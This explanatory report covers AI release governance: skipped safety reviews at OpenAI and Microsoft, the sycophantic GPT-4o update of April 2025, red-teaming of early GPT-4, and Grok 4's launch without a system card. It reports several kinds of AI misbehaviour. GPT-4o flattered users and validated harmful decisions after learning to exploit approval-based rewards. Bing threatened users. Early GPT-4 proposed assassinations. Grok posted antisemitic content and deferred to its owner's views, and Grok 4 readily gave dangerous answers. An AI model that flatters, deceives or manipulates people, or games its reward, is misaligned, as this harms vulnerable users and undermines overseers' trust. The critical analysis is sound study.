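Altman may have believed what he said, since chief executives often rely on others to tell them which approvals have come through. Toner could still check his statement because she knew that the features existed and that each should have an approval on file. A missing document suggested that a feature had not been approved. The directors could not check the India test this way because they had never heard of it.

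The second dispute concerned a model that OpenAI released later. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified about it in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in a video deposition played in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

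Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

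Murati's answer is better evidence, because she was describing under oath a conversation she had taken part in. It concerns a different kind of failure from the one in India, where Microsoft ran a test without consulting the board. Murati, a senior executive at OpenAI, testified that she was falsely assured that consulting the board was unnecessary. If she had accepted that assurance, users would again have been given a model that the board had not reviewed.

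### How far the trial evidence goes

The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the India test. She said that the model itself posed no great risk, but that skipping the review set a bad precedent for more powerful models. This distinction is fair. Whichever model wrote the replies in India, their known fault was rudeness, which is not catastrophic. But a company that skips a review can't know in advance that its model is harmless.

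Campbell's broader account of OpenAI's direction is less certain. She said that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She had left at the end of 2024, after learning that it would dissolve her team. Former employees who leave over such changes can be right about them, but disappointment may also affect what they remember.

In recorded testimony, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them, and she listed resistance to oversight and lying among their concerns. She had voted to dismiss him and resigned after he came back, so she had her own decision to justify. Murati had wanted Altman to stay, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* reports her complaint that he told different people opposite things. She ran her own AI company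 by the time of the trial.

Musk's side chose the evidence to support its case, and Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to build powerful AI safely. If Altman was right about Musk, that is a reason to ask what Musk's lawyers left out, but it does not make Murati's or McCauley's recollections false.

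OpenAI won the case, which was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The outcome did not decide whether Microsoft had skipped a safety review. Microsoft had conceded two years earlier that it had, so that fact does not depend on the trial testimony. The evidence about how much Altman knew, and whether he misled his colleagues about approvals, comes mainly from the witnesses. OpenAI responded to the original whistle-blowers in general terms. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

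### Why the board could not stop the test

The safety board could examine only the models that someone brought to it, so it relied on people who wanted to run a test to remember, and be willing, to ask for permission first. By the second half of 2022, Microsoft had access to GPT-4, owned Bing and already had users in India trying its chatbot. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models. Microsoft could therefore put GPT-4 in front of users without any technical step that required the board's consent.

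As a result, the board's own records could look complete even if some releases had skipped its review. Suppose the two companies carried out ten releases and tests in a year and submitted nine. The board could truthfully report that it had reviewed every case it received, and its files would have no record of the tenth. To find the missing case, someone would have to compare those files with a list of everything users had been given. Microsoft did not mention such a comparison in its description of the process to the UK government.

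Once the board learned of the India test, it had only poor options. It could have told Microsoft to stop, but if the members from the two companies disagreed, it is unclear whose view would have prevailed. OpenAI also had good reason to avoid a quarrel, since it relied on Microsoft's computing power and Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023. Otherwise, the board could review the test late or let it pass. A late review was easier to pass than an early one, because people had already been using the model and a refusal would have meant admitting that it should never have reached them. The reviewers may still have looked carefully and found nothing serious.

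The arrangement, as Microsoft described it, also did not oblige anyone to report a skipped review to OpenAI's directors, a regulator or the users concerned. Employees who knew about the skipped review faced obstacles to reporting it. In their open letter, Kokotajlo and the others complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised them, pointed out that whistle-blower laws typically protect people who report illegal acts. Skipping a voluntary review is probably not illegal, so an employee who revealed it might have had no protection. Held said that OpenAI had an anonymous hotline, but reports to it would at best have reached people at OpenAI, some of whom already knew.

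Kokotajlo spoke out only after he had resigned and refused to sign a clause that barred departing staff from criticising the company. He was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. If the public has to rely on people willing to make such a sacrifice, it will learn of few failures in the process, and it will learn of them late. Former staff raised a similar concern about the shortened testing of GPT-4o in 2024.

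Some of these weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. OpenAI could have withheld a model from any product with outside users until the board had signed off, though this would have been hard to enforce while Microsoft ran the computers. The companies could also have required anyone who discovered an unreviewed test to notify both companies' directors within a few days. Microsoft went further in its paper and supported a licensing regime for the most capable models, with close communication between developers and regulators. Under that regime, a company could lose its licence for skipping a review, and the regulator would have a right to be told about it.

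An earlier review might still not have prevented Bing's public failures. By Microsoft's account, the version it launched in February 2023 had approval, but it still threatened users. The review would have been more useful for setting conditions on the test. Before agreeing to the test, the board could have asked Microsoft to keep the conversations, read a sample of the long ones and report back before any wider release. The board might then have seen Gupta's exchange as a test result, weeks before the launch.

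## Expert testers whose doubts did not stop a release

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers had doubts about the new version. The people deciding on the launch weighed those doubts against favorable scores and user ratings, and released the update. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from an account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, a week after the release, and from a *New York Times* investigation of November 2025, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

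### How the update changed the model

By then OpenAI had issued five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since first releasing it in May 2024. For each update, engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

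The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The employees who talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

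Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another signal with the same scores and weight as the approval signal, the two together count for two-fifths, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though a test of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

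Lambert (2025), an outside researcher, makes an informed guess in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that the main model learned to exploit it. He doubts that thumbs-up is a good measure of quality, because people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less clear who presses thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. ChatGPT users who press the buttons are always rating replies to their own prompts.

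### What the checks showed

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers produced many candidates for the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. He recalled that when the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

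| Check before launch | Result for the update | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour | No, because none tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | Only in part, through questions on topics such as suicide and health |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | No, because users could reward it |
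| Expert testing | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Yes |

OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. Its account mentions none for this update.

The good results in the table share a blind spot, so they are not three independent confirmations. The A/B test also nearly repeated the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether users liked it. A good score showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for the people reading them.

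The choice of comparison may also have hidden part of the problem. Before HH, ChatGPT ran on GG, a version from late March. Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so GG was already affected. Comparing the two could show at most how much more sycophantic HH was.

### What the testers flagged

OpenAI said its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Some had also indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into release tests.

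Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US enforcement agencies, quotes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" from the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its chatbot. Under those rules, when users ask for criticism of their ideas, the chatbot should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

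Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the objections more specifically. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check and found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too ready to validate the user in exaggerated language. Whatever word the testers used, this is a fair description of sycophancy. Three employees said the team had set up its Slack channel because of the same problem.

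Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's denial covers only what people flagged in hands-on testing, so the team might have discussed sycophancy on Slack while its formal feedback mentioned only tone. In that case, OpenAI's account would have led readers to underestimate what its staff knew. The *Times* places the channel before the launch decision but gives no date for it. Its sources were recalling events from months earlier, and by then OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave the company a reason to be guarded and may have influenced its employees' memories. Some testers had probably identified the problem, but it is unclear whether the people who approved the launch heard it called sycophancy.

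Calling the problem sycophancy rather than style would have made it harder for an executive to set aside, because sycophancy breaches the Model Spec, while style sounds like a matter of taste.

OpenAI's leaders had other evidence from March, when Altman and others received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to a few of his lieutenants. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they had alerted the company to this new behaviour. The emails concerned versions before HH, but they were a reason to examine closely any update that made the chatbot more agreeable. OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of distress.

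The company also had reason not to take higher return rates as a sign that users were better off. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.

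### An invented A/B test

An A/B test can favour the more harmful of two versions. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a developer gives 10,000 users the old version and 10,000 the new one, and each user has one conversation. Approval rises from 70% (7,000 users) to 72% (7,200 users). To find out whether chance could explain the gain, an analyst divides it by its standard error. The average approval rate is 71%, so the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 × 2/10,000), or about 0.0064, and the z-score is 0.02/0.0064, or about 3.1. If users liked the two versions equally, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one test in 500.

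Meanwhile, the number of conversations in which the chatbot validates something harmful, such as a decision to stop taking prescribed medication, rises from 2 to 10. No metric records this increase, and if the users liked the replies, those conversations even count as approvals.

Counting the harmful cases would have been of limited help. If the two versions were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. Lambert estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. A team with 100 such measures would see about four splits this uneven by chance, and could easily dismiss this one as noise.

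The approval gain is therefore much better established than the harm, although the harm may matter more. The new version gets 25 extra approvals for every extra harmful conversation, and the test does not measure whether that trade is acceptable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each user had one conversation a week, the same rates would produce 500,000 harmful conversations a week instead of 100,000.

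Expert testers have an advantage here because they choose what to talk about. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 users in each group asked the chatbot to approve a dangerous plan, and the old version approved 2 of the 20 plans while the new version approved 10. A tester who tried five such conversations would have a 97% chance of getting at least one bad reply from the new version, compared with 41% from the old.

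OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that harmful replies in sensitive situations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the resulting estimates have wide error bars.

The example covers only the rare, serious failures. HH's everyday flattery was common, so the real A/B users must have seen plenty of it and apparently didn't mind, possibly because people in an A/B test see only their own conversations. Users may enjoy being called a genius less once they see screenshots of hundreds of strangers getting the same compliment.

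### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" despite good test results. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. In the same account, it called this the wrong decision and said the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures.

Lambert has some sympathy with the people who made the decision. He writes that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out why, so relying on such judgments feels risky. Researchers and engineers are also used to trusting what they can measure. A company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. Willison, after reading OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

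Willison's criticism is the stronger one because OpenAI had more than two options. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written fifty similar prompts and compared the replies from HH and GG. That might have taken a day or two and would have given OpenAI a count of the troubling replies rather than only the testers' impressions. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline that ruled this out.

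The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", although the testers had expressed doubts about its personality.

Users complained right away. One had jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. Other reports were more serious. In one case quoted by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger.

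OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers.

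The rollback did not remove the problem entirely, because GG, the version it restored, had it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It would be wrong to blame these crises on the April update itself, because that version, HH, was in general use for only a few days, and some of the troubling conversations started before it or continued long after.

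Some respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because users objected, but Lambert attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. The leading people he has talked to who train chatbot behaviour say they don't think about keeping users hooked at all. Later reporting complicates his account, since return rates helped HH win the A/B test. His account and the reporting can both be right if the people who chose between the candidates counted engagement as a success, even though the people who trained them weren't aiming for it.

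### An outside tester who went to the board

About two and a half years earlier, Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, had taken his doubts about GPT-4 past the team running the tests to one of OpenAI's directors. He told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, days after the directors dismissed Altman. His company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and got early access to the model in August 2022. Impressed and somewhat alarmed, he asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to its red team.

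Labenz says that he spent two months on the project, unpaid, at 80 hours a week, and thought it was poor. He counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and says OpenAI gave them little guidance. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) describes a larger effort, with some 50 academics and experts over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. The two counts may cover different periods or groups, but White's result shows that at least some testers were doing serious work.

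The early model tried to satisfy any request. When Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it proposed assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request. Labenz asked this version how to kill the most people possible, and it did not refuse.

He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the benefits would far outweigh the harm. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control and that its successor might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release. The staff thanked him for the feedback and said they could not tell him.

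After consulting friends in AI safety research, Labenz approached a member of the board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside it. When the board member looked into it, OpenAI staff told her that Labenz could not be trusted. She then wrote to him, in his paraphrase, that she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions and that she would handle the matter internally from there.

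Readers have only Labenz's account of these exchanges, which he wrote about a year later, during a public fight over Altman. OpenAI had a plausible reason to remove Labenz, since by his own account he had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. Helen Toner, a director at the time of ChatGPT's launch, later told an interviewer that the board had learned of it from Twitter, Fortune reported. She was not responding to Labenz, but her remark fits his description of directors who knew little about what the company was building.

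Labenz was testing in the same months that Microsoft tried an early GPT-4 in India, but his findings were not a warning about Bing. He found a model that would help anyone do anything, whereas Bing's users met one that became hostile towards them. He wanted OpenAI to establish control before building something stronger, but he did not ask it to stop the launch.

Later events partly support Labenz. When OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model, he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had seen as a tester, and he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. But one of his original prompts, which made the model write messages to trick a particular person into giving up information, worked on every version of GPT-4 before GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo still complied when he worded the request more subtly. He believed OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost.

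Precise evidence from testers helps only if a company has decided in advance which results would make it hold a model back or fix it first. The testers of the 2025 update had offered a vague impression, but Labenz had prompts that anyone at OpenAI could have tried, and one of them still worked a year later.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The account of 2 May 2025 committed OpenAI to several changes:

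- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary and even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in final decisions.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
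- It would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three days earlier OpenAI had also said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches is the most important, because it would have changed the April decision. It is also the hardest to check, since system cards describe released models and there might be no public record of a launch that OpenAI blocked. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

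There is good evidence that OpenAI added the missing test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

These figures warrant some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring system detects but keep subtler kinds. The A/B results are more persuasive because they come from real conversations, but if the same system graded those replies, it would have missed the same subtler flattery. Outside tests give some reassurance. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better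 at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but it still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on this update and cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

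By November, OpenAI's standard pre-launch checks covered mental health and emotional reliance, and GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on both than the October model it was replacing. On deliberately difficult conversations, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 5.6% to 11.7% for mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance. OpenAI called these regressions slight and said the new model still did much better than the one from August. The A/B test suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model, published the figures and promised to investigate further.

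This process was better than April's, because OpenAI had measured the behaviour and published the unflattering result. Releasing the model did not necessarily break the promise either, since OpenAI could consider a decline as a reason to block the launch and still decide to go ahead. But the card gives no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how bad the figures would have had to be to stop the release.

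OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The measure that had favoured HH in April was therefore still a company target six months later, though nothing in the card shows that the pressure affected the decision on GPT-5.1.

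The testers' place in the company also changed. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes an August 2025 memo that moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that handles the later stages of training. The team could now give its views earlier, while a model is still easy to change. But it also reports to the head of the group whose work it judges, which may make it harder to object bluntly.

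In a later case, users complained after GPT-5.1 came out that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins over replies to the same problem that did not. Training then spread the habit to conversations where users had not chosen that personality.

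When OpenAI staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, they immediately noticed the goblins. The model's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress them and went ahead with the release. The fault was harmless and gave no reason to delay. The case is mild evidence that OpenAI now acts on what its staff notice, but it also shows that a reward signal could still change a model's manner across several releases before anyone worked out why.

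The tests have become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes simulated users who hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance and respond to what the model says. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, rather than only the last, as in its standard tests. The company also checked for harmful replies during its online experiments before launch and found no increase. That check addresses the gap in the invented A/B test, where nobody counted the harmful conversations, but it doesn't make rare events easier to measure.

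OpenAI has also kept its promise to document smaller changes in at least some cases. In August 2026 it published a safety document for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, the kind of release it had not announced in April 2025. OpenAI measured safety at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and for the first time included tests designed for users under 18.

There is less public evidence on whether concerns block a release. OpenAI has disclosed what it noticed about the behaviour of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 before their release, and it launched both.

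## Grok 4 and other launches without a system card

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 despite its weaker results on mental health, but it published those results, so anyone could question the decision. xAI published nothing comparable when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and released a system card only after changing the product.

### What a card reports and why its date matters

The tests in a system card usually cover several kinds of risk. xAI groups its tests by whether people can abuse the model, whether the model tends to deceive or manipulate people, and whether it has dual-use knowledge, which can be used both for ordinary science and to make weapons.

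A system card published at launch lets customers and critics judge a model before anyone relies on it, and it records what the developer knew at that point. If the card comes out after an incident, readers can't tell which parts the developer would have written had the incident not happened. A company can also change a hosted model from one week to the next, so a late card may describe a safer product than the one early users had.

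GPT-4's system card, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, shows how much a developer can disclose. OpenAI had given early versions to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023) reports that these specialists found the model could save an attacker research time by presenting obscure public information in a form that a non-expert could follow, and could critique a user's plan for acquiring materials. OpenAI wrote that it had reduced such replies in the released version but that "many risks still remain".

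Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI evaluation, found the system card unusually extensive, but warned that internal testing can put pressure on a company to "shove things under the rug". The card still came late for some users, because Bing had already been running on GPT-4 for about five weeks.

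Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that an outside tester, Apollo Research, advised against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic released a later version, and the public learned of the advice from the company rather than after a public failure. Anthropic also keeps a dated list of changes to the card, including a September 2025 correction to some test figures.

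### The July posts and the launch

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began praising Adolf Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The account was running on Grok 3. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. The company later apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior".

xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so outsiders looked there for the cause. Willison suspected a recent instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 12 July, however, xAI blamed other instructions, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". These were missing from the prompts it had published, so anyone who had relied on them to understand Grok's behaviour had been working from an incomplete record.

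The software developer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation. Willison quotes him arguing that similar prompt changes don't make other companies' models produce racist output, so xAI's approach to safety must have been looser from the start. If Bicking was right, the posts gave xAI a reason to check whether Grok 4 had the same weakness before launching it.

xAI introduced Grok 4 the following evening, in a demonstration that lasted about an hour. Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level", but Axios noted that neither he nor his team mentioned the posts.

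Soon after the launch, xAI acknowledged two problems with the new model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and sometimes returned the MechaHitler meme. It also searched for Musk's views, which xAI said it did to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompts to correct both problems.

These faults differ in how easily testing could have revealed them. The meme dated from the day before the launch, so earlier tests could not have caught the surname problem. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions did not depend on a recent event, and a tester who asked it about a few political controversies and read its search queries would probably have noticed them. There is no public information on whether anyone at xAI noticed them.

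### Criticism and the company's reply

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes his complaints that there was no system card, that Grok gave dangerous advice and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor but said his objection was "not about competition".

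Samuel Marks of Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had problems with their own safety reporting, but said they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found, whereas "xAI does not". Marks could see that documentation was missing, but he could not know whether xAI had tested the model.

xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. These measure what a model could help someone do, for instance in biology or hacking. They don't establish whether it will refuse to help, so his reply left Barak's question about safety training open.

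Both critics had an interest in making xAI look bad, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing and try the model. Nolan reports that xAI had also signed international commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to disclose what its models can do and to be transparent about its risk assessments. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or would be published.

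Some of the missing evidence came from *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), an anonymous researcher's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The researcher tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July and got detailed answers to several kinds of dangerous request without any sophisticated attempt to get round its safeguards. In its visible reasoning, the model often identified a request as dangerous or illegal before complying. By 15 July xAI had added simple keyword filters, but the researcher found that the methods in the post still worked.

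One person chose these examples, so they can't show how often Grok 4 gave such answers. They are still good evidence of weak safeguards, because a well-protected model would have refused most of these requests.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends mainly on how capable models become and has little to do with refusals, and that skipping "safety theater" is not negligence. After xAI published its card, another pointed out that the company relied on refusals and filters to prevent misuse of Grok 4. If they didn't work, xAI had failed at something it was trying to do.

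### The card of August 2025

xAI dated its Grok 4 card 20 August and published a new Risk Management Framework with it. The card's main results are below.

| What xAI tested | Result for Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests with clear criminal intent | 0% |
| Carrying out harmful tasks that take several steps | 14% |
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | 43% |
| Losing accuracy when a user suggests a wrong answer | 7% |
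| Treating two sides of a political question differently | 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60–71%, against 22.1% for human experts |
| Finding mistakes in biology protocols | 44–47%, against 38.4% for human experts |

xAI called Grok 4's biology capabilities its area of highest concern and said that it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons because of them. Marks had asked in July whether the unpublished evaluations would call for extra safeguards. For biology the answer was yes, but users had been able to reach the model for several days before the anonymous researcher saw any filters.

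The Grok 4 card gives no dates for these biology tests, so it is unclear whether xAI had the results before the launch. If it did, it released the model knowing that the model needed strong safeguards; otherwise, it launched without knowing how dangerous the model's knowledge was. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), written a month later, states that the company evaluated that model "prior to release". The Grok 4 card has no such statement, although this may only reflect hurried drafting.

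xAI also says that it tested the versions "now available" to customers, which by then had a system prompt and filters to reduce misuse. The 0% for criminal requests therefore describes Grok 4 in August. It neither contradicts the July test nor shows what early users could have obtained.

The refusal figure looks too favourable even for August. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon after the card came out, though it later stopped. AI Lab Watch suggests that the refusal test may have been unrealistic. The test used requests that made the user's harmful intent clear, but a person seeking dangerous information can simply ask a technical question.

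Microsoft also tested Grok 4 and found it less aligned than other models it offered directly through its Azure cloud service. In its catalogue entry for Grok 4, last updated in September 2025, Microsoft told customers that the model carried a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling the model, so its criticism is more persuasive than that of xAI's competitors.

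The card covered little of what had caused the public incidents in July. xAI reported no test for antisemitic or hateful replies. Its test of political bias compared the tone of answers to mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A model could score well on this test and still look up Musk's opinion before answering.

AI Lab Watch also found that xAI had altered the card without saying so. The original version credited the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing Grok 4. The institute had reportedly found that the model without safeguards, like other leading models of the time, might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the institute's name and this finding but left the card dated 20 August. It kept the reassuring statement that the model's hacking skills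 were below those of a human professional in third-party tests. xAI may have had an innocent reason for the changes, such as an agreement not to name the institute, but readers of the later version could no longer ask the evaluator whether xAI had reported its work fairly.

### The limit on dishonesty

In the framework, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, the public test on which Grok 4 scored 43%. For each question, testers first get the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask for its belief in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. In an example from AI Lab Watch, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no in the neutral setting, the answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

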